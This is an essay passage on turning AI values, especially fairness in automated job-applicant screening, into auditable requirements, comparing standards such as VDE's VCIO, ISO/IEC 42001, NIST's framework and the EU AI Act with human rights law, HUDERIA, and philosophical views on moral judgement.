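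Two years later VDE published a more detailed version, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), written with experts from universities and companies including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF. This version uses averages. Each grade has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the indicator scores to get a grade for each criterion, then averages the criterion scores to get a grade for the value, rounding each time. When combining indicators, but not criteria, the assessor makes two exceptions. A G on certain essential indicators gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on certain others gives it an A.

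This matters a great deal for fairness, which has three equally weighted criteria: assuring fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose the vendor of a screening system did nothing about bias and gets a G for development. It also monitors its suppliers, looks after the people who label its data, and runs on renewable energy, so it gets an A for the other two. Its scores of 6, 0 and 0 average 2, and the system gets a C for fairness because the two A's offset the G. Under the 2020 method, whoever set the minimums could have prevented this by requiring at least a C for work on bias before a system could get a C overall.

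### Fairness in the screening of job applicants

An employer could break fairness down by starting with the norm that it should not disadvantage applicants because of their sex, then deriving two requirements from it. First, the system should recommend qualified men and women for interview at similar rates. Second, rejected applicants should be able to have a person reconsider the decision. The employer could then put these requirements into practice with three controls.

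| Control | Requirement it serves | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter an analyst compares the rates for qualified men and women, and investigates any gap of more than five percentage points | Similar rates | The underlying data, so that the auditor can recalculate the rates; notes on each investigation and what changed afterwards |
| No new version of the software goes live until the head of recruitment signs off its test results | Similar rates | The vendor's list of updates, to compare with the dates of the sign-offs |
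| A recruiter who took no part in the rejection reviews each objection within two weeks and records the reasons | Human reconsideration | A random sample of objections; how long reviewers spent on them; how often they reversed the decision |

This improves on a promise to be fair because the auditor can discover that the employer skipped a test or that reviewers spend forty seconds on each objection, and can show the evidence to others.

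A critic could also attack several decisions in this breakdown. If the employer defines "qualified" as having five years of uninterrupted experience, the comparison will leave out many women who took time off to raise children. The five-point threshold would not trigger an investigation of a gap between 50% and 45%, which is modest, or of a gap between 6% and 1%, which means that the system recommends men six times as often. The employer has also left out age, ethnicity and disability. More fundamentally, a critic could question construct validity, meaning whether interview rates capture what people mean by fairness at all.

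A supporter would reply that the employer can fix each of these faults by using a ratio instead of a difference, redefining "qualified" and adding more groups. The supporter would also point out that the critic could find the faults only because the employer had written its decisions down.

### The existing instruments

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI also moved from general principles to specific questions. Its 2019 guidelines turn ethical principles into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), from the same group, then turns these requirements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. More than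 350 stakeholders helped pilot an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

Many of the questions are about procedures, such as whether the organisation has taken steps to stop users relying too heavily on the system, and whether the people who oversee it have had specific training. The expert group also recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand, with questions on whether the organisation has processes to test for discrimination and to correct it. An employer could answer yes to both and still have a biased system. The expert group acknowledges this limit and does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Organisations can also pick the questions they find relevant.

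IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the design process. A team first describes how and where people will use the system. It then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks those values, derives "ethical value requirements" from them, and turns these into system requirements that it tracks through the design. This is close to van de Poel's hierarchy, with a procedure for each step. A team conforms by following the procedure, and the standard does not set a level of fairness that the finished product must reach.

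ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard that covers a whole organisation, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Independent bodies can certify that the management system meets the standard, but the certificate does not mean that they have tested a particular screening system for bias.

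The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping a screening system means establishing its context and whom it could harm, measuring means assessing those risks, and managing means deciding what to do about them. One of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI is "fair – with harmful bias managed". The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It is also open to political change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

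| Instrument | What it mainly examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU assessment list | An organisation's practices around one system | Self-assessment, no certificate |
| IEEE 7000 | The process of designing a system | Conformity with the process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Certificate for the management system |
| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of risk | Voluntary guidance, no certificate |
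| VDE's VCIO specification | A product, often through evidence about how developers made it | Grades from A to G |

Only VDE's specification is meant to grade a product, and even its grades depend heavily on process. One of its fairness indicators is whether the developer has metrics to track fairness. A developer with a single metric gets an E, while one with several gets an A if the metrics match its definition of fairness, were worked out with the people affected, and are published. The grade for this indicator does not depend on the results, so a developer that meets these conditions could get an A even if its metrics showed that its system recommends twice as many men as women.

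The EU's AI Act may more closely link requirements for a company's processes with requirements for its products. It classes most recruitment software as high-risk and sets legal requirements for the system itself, including for its data, accuracy and human oversight. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" that spell out these requirements. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 alone does not create this presumption. Vendors of recruitment software would normally assess conformity themselves.

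*Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023) lists both leading the 2020 VCIO project and chairing the European committee on AI standards among VDE's activities. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for systems such as recruitment software until as late as December 2027, largely because the standards were not ready. The delay suggests that turning a value into something an auditor can check is slow and contentious even when a law requires it.

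### Whether the breakdown loses part of the value

Critics object that a list of requirements never contains the whole value. Van de Poel uses the example of chicken housing, which Delft Design for Values (2018) also takes up. The value is animal welfare, the norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area for each hen. In the late 1980s European law set that minimum at 450 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper, which a battery cage could meet. An engineer who worked only from the requirement would have designed a better cage and had no reason to ask whether anyone should keep hens in cages.

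A screening system can go wrong in the same way. The employer's three controls all concern how the system treats applicants, not whether software should be rejecting people at all.

Supporters have a good answer to part of this, because designers can include the question of whether to use AI at all. The EU expert group's idea of a "human in command" includes being able to decide not to use an AI system in a given situation. The AI Ethics Impact Group sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much harm they could do and how far people depend on the decision. It would allow no algorithmic decision-making in the highest class.

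A later breakdown can also add what an earlier one left out. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) describe a woman who has already lost interest in a job when a system rejects her application because of her sex. The rejection still wrongs her, but an assessment that looks only at consequences would miss this because she has suffered no loss. Partly for this reason, they insert principles, which state how people ought to act, between the values and the criteria of VCIO. They also argue that no single breakdown works everywhere, and they built separate ones for a robot that searches for radioactive hazards and for face-swapping software.

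Van de Poel's safeguard is to test prototypes and keep monitoring a product in use, because designers cannot foresee all its effects and because values change. In the case of the hens, people did go back to the value and ask what the floor-area requirement was for, and the EU banned conventional battery cages from 2012. But that took more than twenty years and a political campaign, and meanwhile farmers who used these cages were complying with the law. People can recover what the breakdown loses if they have both a reason to revise it and the power to do so. An auditor whose job is to check three controls usually has neither. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any specification could be complete, since the next case may always call for fresh judgement.

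### Whether a certified process can produce an unfair system

The other main objection is that a company can meet every requirement of a process standard and still treat people unfairly. A vendor might have a bias policy, a trained team and scheduled tests, and decide after every test that the gap between men and women is acceptable. If the standard requires the vendor to evaluate the gap but sets no limit on it, the auditor has no grounds to object.

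The AI Ethics Impact Group shares this worry. It warned that looking only at process invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and leaves sensitive decisions to internal committees that outsiders cannot see. Checks on the system are easier to verify and compare, but they work less well when people disagree about what a value requires, so the group wanted to check both the process and the system.

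Some evidence suggests that people in industry distrust existing certificates. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose organisations use AI in their core business. Eleven complained of a lack of standards specific to trustworthy AI, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Three thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted technical assessments of AI systems in real time. Two reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and none of the interviewees built machine-learning models for a living, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common these problems are. Still, auditors could plausibly face such pressure wherever the company being audited pays for the audit.

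Defenders of process standards can reply that an organisation with no process is unlikely to do better. An employer that never compares interview rates may discriminate for years without knowing it. Requiring it to make the comparison and record who accepted the result does not make the system fair, but it makes unfairness easier to find and gives a regulator or court evidence to examine.

That is a strong reason to require such processes, but only a weak reason to treat a certificate as proof of fairness. A certificate could come closer to proof if auditors also tested the system's results against a limit, such as a maximum gap in interview rates. Somebody would have to choose that limit, and the standards bodies have mostly declined to. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grades and let companies, users and governments decide what is good enough.

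## The view that human rights law should do the work

Many human rights lawyers would point out that legislatures and courts have spent decades setting the kinds of limits that standards bodies hesitate to set. They have worked out what counts as discrimination, when an employer has to explain why it rejected an applicant, and who can order it to pay compensation. On this view, anyone who wants to govern AI should start from those answers instead of writing another list of values.

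### What human rights have that ethics principles lack

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna argue for human rights law in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centered Design, Deliberation, and Oversight: An End to Ethics Washing* (2020). Ethics washing means using ethical language to look responsible and put off regulation. They object that voluntary ethics codes do not settle which norms count as ethical, so each company can choose the ones that suit it, and that nobody independent enforces the codes. Human rights already have agreed texts, and courts to interpret and enforce them.

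Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna propose that developers consult the people a system affects, design it to respect their rights, test it before and after release, and keep evidence of all this. An independent body with powers to investigate and punish would then check the result, whereas an auditor who certifies management systems can do little more than withhold the certificate.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Latonero relied more on how widely human rights are already accepted. Every UN member state has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties, and no AI ethics framework can match that level of acceptance.

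Courts can also give vague duties some content. In 2006 a German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, without an interview and without giving reasons. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, but could not find out whom the company had hired. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat a refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. Once the facts suggest it, EU law makes the employer prove that it did not discriminate.

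The case did not involve AI, but it is easy to apply to it. If an employer tells a rejected applicant "the software decided and we can't say why", a court may count the lack of explanation against the employer. Ignoring the OECD's request for explanations carries no such risk.

Courts have applied human rights law to algorithms too. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from public bodies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government had to stop using it.

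### The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

The defendant in the SyRI case was a state, whereas most job applicants are dealing with a company. The main international text on companies' human rights responsibilities is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It has three parts: states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The second part applies to every company, even where local law requires less, but the Guiding Principles are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding.

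A company respects rights mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuous process with four steps:

1. It finds out whom its activities harm or could harm, and consults them. An employer might ask deaf applicants how they got on with its video interview.
2. It acts on what it finds, for instance by offering a written alternative.
3. It tracks whether this worked, perhaps by comparing how many deaf applicants finish the process before and after.
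4. It tells the people affected, and often the public, what it has done.

Human rights due diligence differs from ordinary corporate risk management, which covers risks to the company. If software wrongly rejects thirty deaf applicants who never find out, the employer faces almost no risk of a lawsuit. The harm to the applicants is just as great as if they had found out, and due diligence is supposed to identify it.

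The Guiding Principles also help determine who has to provide the remedy, which UNESCO left open, by looking at how a company is involved. An employer that sets its software to reject anyone over 50 causes the harm, and a vendor that recommends this setting contributes to it. Both should help put things right. An investor in the vendor may be linked to the harm only through that business relationship, in which case it should use whatever influence it has to stop the harm. Real cases will often fall between these categories, but an applicant at least has some grounds for saying that the employer cannot just blame the vendor.

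The UN human rights office has since applied the same idea to governments. Its June 2026 report made due diligence the central concept for states' own obligations throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* explains that the obligations cover systems states buy or sell as well as those they build, and that the office was especially concerned about high-risk public and military uses.

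### HUDERIA step by step

Due diligence usually includes an impact assessment, a structured inquiry into whom a system may harm, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Its purpose is to guide decisions about the system. ECNL and Data & Society, two non-profits that work on digital rights, see it as one tool for due diligence rather than the whole of it.

The Council of Europe has developed a detailed method for AI called HUDERIA, based on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements and a review that continues until the system goes out of use. Companies and public bodies can both use the method, and can change the order or take only the parts they need.

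The first element is context-based risk analysis. A team describes what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it may affect, then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. These can be in the setting where the system will be used, in its design, or in how the organisation deploys it. For a system that screens job applicants, examples might be an industry that has rarely hired women, training data from past employees, and recruiters untrained in the software.

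The Council of Europe uses a civil service recruitment tool to show that a system can have a high-impact function outside a safety-critical sector. Its other hiring example is a regional employment agency that uses machine learning to filter about 10,000 applicants a year for short public-sector contracts. The Council classes this as a "moderate" number of people, more than for a charity's chatbot and fewer than for a national health insurer.

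The team then maps possible effects on particular rights and decides how much more assessment is needed. If serious effects are unlikely, it can stop the assessment there. It also considers "zero questions" about whether to use the system at all, such as whether existing methods would do the job better and whether the data are good enough. An employer that gets forty applications a year, for example, might decide that two recruiters can read them without the system. The team can also abandon a system because its use is incompatible with human rights, however useful it might be.

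Next, the team engages stakeholders if it decides this is necessary. It works out who is most at risk and who has least influence over the system, and considers what its own members are likely to miss. A team of graduates in their thirties may not realise how a 58-year-old warehouse worker experiences an online personality test. Job applicants are hard to consult because most have no continuing relationship with the employer, so the team may have to approach a trade union or a disability organisation instead.

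In the risk and impact assessment, the team reviews the harms it has identified, looks for others, and asks how each could occur. It then judges how severe and how likely each one is.

The mitigation plan sets out responses to harm in order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to the position they were in, or compensate them. An employer could avoid harm by dropping a test that disadvantages dyslexic applicants, or reduce it by having a recruiter check borderline scores. If it has already rejected people wrongly, it could invite them to interview, or compensate them if the job is no longer available. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* also uses recruitment as its example, and mentions adjusting a biased algorithm or adding human controls. The plan should also state who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how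 people can get a remedy.

The iterative review repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change. Suppose a recession leaves thousands of capable people with a year's gap in their CVs. A model trained on older CVs may score them lower because of the gap, even though the software has not changed.

HUDERIA is closer to the instruments in the previous section than one might expect from the arguments for human rights. It contains processes, documentation and many questions. The main difference is that a team has to compare the answers with existing legal rights, so it cannot define the harms however it likes. But the Council of Europe leaves the thresholds and the method of assessment to the authorities or the project team, and its supporting material on risk sets no minimum standards. As with a process standard, an employer could therefore follow every step and still treat applicants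 unfairly.

### Judging how severe and how probable a harm is

HUDERIA uses four variables: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long. Reversibility is how far people can return to their position before the harm. These three make up severity, an idea the Council of Europe shares with the UN Guiding Principles.

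Suppose an employer screens 10,000 applicants a year and finds two problems. Its system gives low marks to people with a career break of more than a year, many of whom are parents or have been ill. The vendor also stores letters from eight applicants who described a health condition to request extra time, and these letters could leak. The team scores each variable from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst.

| Variable | Low marks for career breaks | Leak of health details |
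|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3: people lose an interview, which matters more to those long out of work | 5: colleagues and future employers may learn of a serious illness |
| Scope | 3: 450 people a year | 1: eight people |
| Reversibility | 2: a recruiter can reconsider while the job is open | 5: nobody can take the information back |
| Probability | 4: tests already show the pattern | 1: the vendor's security is good |

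When teams assess scope, the Council of Europe wants them to consider the share of a group that is affected, which it calls the group's level of exposure, as well as the total number of people. The 450 people who miss out are only 4.5% of all applicants, but if 600 applicants had a career break, the system has shut out three-quarters of them. Teams should also consider what happens when other organisations use similar systems. A parent rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if the next ten employers have bought the same software.

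The choice of formula matters even more. If the team adds the scores, both problems get 12. If it multiplies them, career breaks get 72 and the leak gets 25, so career breaks look nearly three times as urgent. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has to prioritise should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible, which could put the leak first. HUDERIA allows both numerical and purely qualitative methods, and suggests that any formula account for grave harm to a few people as well as milder harm to many. It does not prescribe a formula, so two competent teams with the same facts could spend their money on different problems.

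### Experience so far

The evidence that these assessments improve decisions is still thin. The Council of Europe (2024) ran a piloting programme while it was developing HUDERIA. Its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* describes a three-day course in Strasbourg the following June, which trained about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and campaigners. This shows that people want to learn the method, but showing that it makes systems safer would require comparing actual systems. In *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab draw on pilot implementations and emphasise difficult trade-offs, which they think need political and legal perspectives as well as technical ones. That fits the example above, where the employer cannot tell from the scores alone what to fix first.

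A better-known assessment is the one Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR in 2018 on its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where people had used the platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. Facebook published the assessment that November and accepted that it had not done enough. By then the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Latonero and Agarwal, in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021), argued that the assessment should also have looked harder at the algorithms that decide which posts people see. An assessment of a recruitment product could just as easily come too late and neglect the product's most important part.

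### The law in late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would require states that join it to provide for assessments of AI's actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and for measures to mitigate them. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* reported that it also covers possible bans or moratoria on certain uses. States can use HUDERIA for these assessments but do not have to, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*.

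The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three required from members. None of the EU's 27 member states appears separately on the list, so the missing ratifications may have to come from signatories such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

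Even once in force, the treaty would leave states much freedom in how they regulate companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures. A job applicant's protection against a private employer could therefore vary widely among countries that have joined the treaty.

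The AI Act has its own fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, an organisation must describe how and how often it will use them, which groups they may affect, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then report the results to the national authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not, though other parts of the Act would apply to it.

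The duty was to start in August 2026. When the EU amended the Act that year, it kept the duty but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. It is the Council's first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights, according to law professor Yuval Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The resolution confirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and names rights that AI may threaten, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. Its preamble calls for due diligence, impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. Under the resolution, states should consider human rights when they regulate AI and take appropriate measures against harm.

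Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. An earlier white paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025), took up the more ambitious idea of a dedicated international bill of human rights for AI. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society organisations regretted that the resolution said too little about AI surveillance and freedom of assembly, and wanted stronger language on harm to marginalised groups.

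"Appropriate measures" is also about as vague as anything in the OECD's principles. A month earlier Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for firmer measures, urging governments to agree on limits for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

### Objections and replies

Some critics consider human rights too Western to govern a global technology. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, rejected this criticism in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), along with the charges that rights are too individualistic, narrow and abstract. The politics of Resolution 63/15 give her some support. According to Velez's statement for the International Commission of Jurists, *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026), Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South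 led the resolution and argued that a few actors should not control the technology. The resolution passed without a vote, but it is not binding, which makes it easier for states to let it through.

Smuha takes the worry about individualism further in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to society, and argues that legal remedies depend too heavily on individuals coming forward to prove they were harmed. Suppose half the employers in a country use software that slightly favours graduates of universities in the capital. No single applicant could show that she was denied a job because of it, but over twenty years the professions would become harder for everyone else to enter. Smuha looks to environmental law for solutions, such as public access to information and a right to go to court without proof of personal harm.

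Human rights law can partly address this. Discrimination law already compares groups, and campaign organisations were among the claimants against SyRI. HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. Courts have also begun to apply human rights to environmental harm. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It rejected the complaints of four individual women but allowed an association of older women to bring the case, which is close to what Smuha wants.

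But that ruling was about a whole country's climate policy, and it would be very hard to show that the electricity used by one screening system violates anybody's rights. Resolution 63/15 recognises that AI can damage the environment, but the organisations that ISHR quotes want the resolution's sponsors to address this in much more depth. Human rights law currently offers less on sustainability than on any of the other four values.

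Another objection is that human rights bind companies only indirectly. This is true of the treaties, but it matters less in hiring than elsewhere, because most countries already forbid employers to discriminate. For other duties, such as explaining a decision or consulting the people it affects, companies often have only the Guiding Principles to follow. Some legislatures have started to impose binding duties. France has required its largest companies to carry out due diligence since 2017, and the EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, though it later limited it to far fewer companies. UN News (2025) reports that courts in Brazil, Britain, Thailand and elsewhere have found that companies can be liable for human rights abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. Governments are still negotiating a binding treaty on the subject.

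Rights are also broad. "Private life" is hardly more precise than "fairness", and states can limit most rights if the limit passes a proportionality test. Supporters of the human rights approach usually reply that courts narrow the meaning case by case and publish their reasons, as they did in Meister's case, which gives later employers more guidance. This works well where there are many cases, but there are still few on AI in recruitment, and software changes faster than appeals move through the courts.

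Rights can also be too narrow. A hiring system might reject everyone who writes a CV in a certain font, because of a meaningless pattern in its training data. If the font has no connection with sex, ethnicity or any other protected characteristic, the rejected applicants probably have no discrimination claim, though most people would still call the system unfair. An advocate of human rights could accept this and say that rights set a minimum and leave the rest of fairness to ethics, management or new legislation.

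The most serious difficulty is enforcement, since a right does little for someone who cannot get a hearing. The UN's institutions are short of money. ISHR reports that cuts have reduced the reporting and resources of the UN's independent human rights experts, and currently affect about one in four thematic mandates. National courts are stronger but slow, and applicants must first suspect that something went wrong. Meister was persistent and had a lawyer and a favourable ruling from the EU's highest court, but Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013, more than six years after she applied for the job. Smuha accepts much of this, and argues that a human rights approach will fail unless governments also pass more specific rules and strengthen the bodies that enforce them.

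## The view that values call for judgement

Many moral philosophers think that acting on a value such as fairness takes judgement. Nobody can write down in advance everything the value requires, so people have to look at the case at hand and decide. Judges also use judgement when they narrow the meaning of "private life" from one case to the next, and most people regard this as a normal part of law.

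Suppose an employer wants reliable staff, so it sets its screening system to mark down applicants who have had more than three jobs in five years. The rule soon marks down a cook whose restaurants kept closing, so the employer adds an exception for closures. Then it marks down a woman who moved with her husband's army postings, and later a man who left two firms after reporting fraud. The employer can easily write an exception for each case once it has come up, but it can't list in advance all the cases that will need one.

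Philosophers call this view the uncodifiability thesis. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, finds an early version in Aristotle, who compared conduct with medicine and navigation, where people have to work out what suits the occasion. The contemporary philosopher John McDowell argued that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a more modest point about language. Rules consist of general words, and someone has to decide, for example, whether an unpaid internship counts as a "job".

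McDowell's claim is hard to prove, because a defender of rules can always propose another exception. But the man who reported fraud needs a decision before anyone has written an exception for his case.

### Narrowing a norm

The philosopher Henry Richardson accepts that general norms are too vague to act on, and proposes narrowing them step by step. He calls this specification, as van de Poel does in his values hierarchy. As Furlan explains, Richardson sets three conditions:

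1. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the general one.
2. The narrower norm must add something substantial about who should act, when, where, why, how or towards whom. Rewording the general norm or attaching an exception to it is not enough.
3. The addition must be relevant to the general norm.

In Furlan's medical example, the general norm of respecting patients' autonomy becomes the narrower norm that, when patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors should follow the instructions they left while they still could. In hiring, "treat applicants fairly" can become "treat applicants fairly by ignoring gaps due to illness or caring when you compare their experience". A recruiter can justify this addition on grounds of fairness, because such gaps are a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. If her manager wants to add "when the post isn't urgent", he has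 to explain what urgency has to do with fairness, which he probably can't do.

Richardson considered it arbitrary to weigh principles against each other and wanted an alternative. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help her, respect for her choice conflicts with concern for her health. A doctor can narrow both norms, rather than weigh them, by asking whether the patient is competent and how large and certain the benefit is. This often removes the conflict. The narrowed norms are still not absolute, so a later case can require another revision, but an auditor needs a requirement that doesn't change before the next audit.

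Furlan sees a tension in Richardson's wanting the narrower norm to preserve the general one but also to change its content enough to resolve conflicts. It is not obvious how it can do both. There is also usually more than one way to narrow a norm. Another employer might specify fairness as rewarding everyone for the years they worked, including those who worked through an illness. That seems to meet Richardson's conditions too, and those conditions do not determine which employer is right.

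### What medical ethics learned from four principles

Doctors have faced this problem for decades. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, now in its eighth edition. It organises medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, not harming, doing good, and justice. The book does not rank them, so doctors have to make them more specific and, where they still conflict, weigh them against each other.

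K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert named this approach "principlism" in 1990, and meant it as a criticism. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, sets out their case. Mill's principle of utility summarises a theory that people can consult when they are unsure how to apply it, but the four principles have no common theory behind them, and no ranking or impartial procedure for settling conflicts between them. Clouser and Gert thought they were more like chapter headings, which "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". The principle of justice, for example, recommends a fair distribution without endorsing any account of what is fair. The same is true of much of what the OECD and UNESCO have written about fairness.

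Beauchamp and Childress largely concede that their principles, until someone specifies them, do little more than classify moral concerns. But doctors never start from the principles alone. They also have the law, the norms of their profession, their own moral intuitions and a morality they share with most other people, and over time they can make all of these consistent with one another.

Annoni replies that this explains where the content comes from but not why anyone should accept it. A doctor who decides to withhold a diagnosis acts as both advocate and judge in her own case. A whole profession can have the same problem. Annoni's example is the World Medical Association's international code of ethics, which doctors mostly drafted and approved themselves. Technology companies that write their own AI principles are in much the same position.

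Gert proposes a two-step test instead. People first describe the case using only morally relevant features that anyone could understand. They then ask what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of conduct was allowed. A policy of rejecting all applicants over 50 would fare badly, since nearly everyone expects to be over 50 one day. Preferring applicants whom current staff recommend is harder to judge, because some people would let all employers do it and others would not. Gert treats such conduct as controversial and does not insist on one answer. His test is useful against self-serving decisions, but it leaves much to judgement.

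### Thick concepts

One explanation for why values are hard to define lies in the words themselves. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished "thick" ethical concepts, such as cruelty and courage, from "thin" ones, such as good and right. Calling someone courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Williams called thick concepts both action-guiding, because they give people reasons to act, and world-guided, because the facts determine whether they apply.

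McDowell argued that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation in a thick concept such as cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs his reasoning. If a neutral description fitted all and only cruel acts, an outsider could use it to identify new cases of cruelty without grasping what is bad about them. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, because cruel acts have nothing in common except that they are cruel. If he is right, an auditor with a neutral checklist for a thick value will eventually misjudge a new case unless she also understands why people care about the value.

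Other philosophers think that thick concepts combine a description with a separate evaluation, even if nobody can yet state the description in full. Our failure to state it is some evidence for McDowell's view, but it isn't conclusive.

It is also unclear which concepts are thick. Samuel Scheffler objected that justice, fairness and rights seem too general to be thick and too descriptive to be thin. Williams later agreed that justice lies in between. Kyle, in *Justice, thick versus thin*, finds Williams's reasons unconvincing, but notes that the exchange led many philosophers to treat the difference between thick and thin as a matter of degree.

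### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, offered a different explanation. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. The title goes to whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and have good arguments, but no general principle could decide between the teams.

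Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice work like this. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added two conditions to exclude cases where people are using one word for different things. All sides must look back to a shared model, as many political movements do to the French Revolution, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what they all admire.

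These ideas fit the five values to quite different degrees.

| Value | Is it thick? | Is it essentially contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Partly: a lawyer can apply many treaty rights without endorsing them, but dignity is harder to apply neutrally | Dignity plausibly is; the treaty rights less so, because courts can settle their legal meaning |
| Fairness | In between: more descriptive than "good", less than "cruel" | Yes, the clearest case of the five |
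| Transparency | Barely: an auditor can establish what an employer disclosed without approving of it | Mostly not: people often use the word for different things |
| Accountability | As a virtue, yes; as a relationship with a forum, hardly | As a virtue, probably |
| Sustainability | Partly: energy use is a plain fact, but what we owe future generations is not | Probably: people share a definition but rank its environmental, social and economic sides differently |

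Fairness comes close to Gallie's example of social justice, which he thought people understand in two ways. On the merit view, each person should get what she has earned. On the cooperative view, everyone who contributes should be able to live decently. An employer that interviews the highest scorers is following the merit view, while one that reserves some interviews for the long-term unemployed is closer to the cooperative view.

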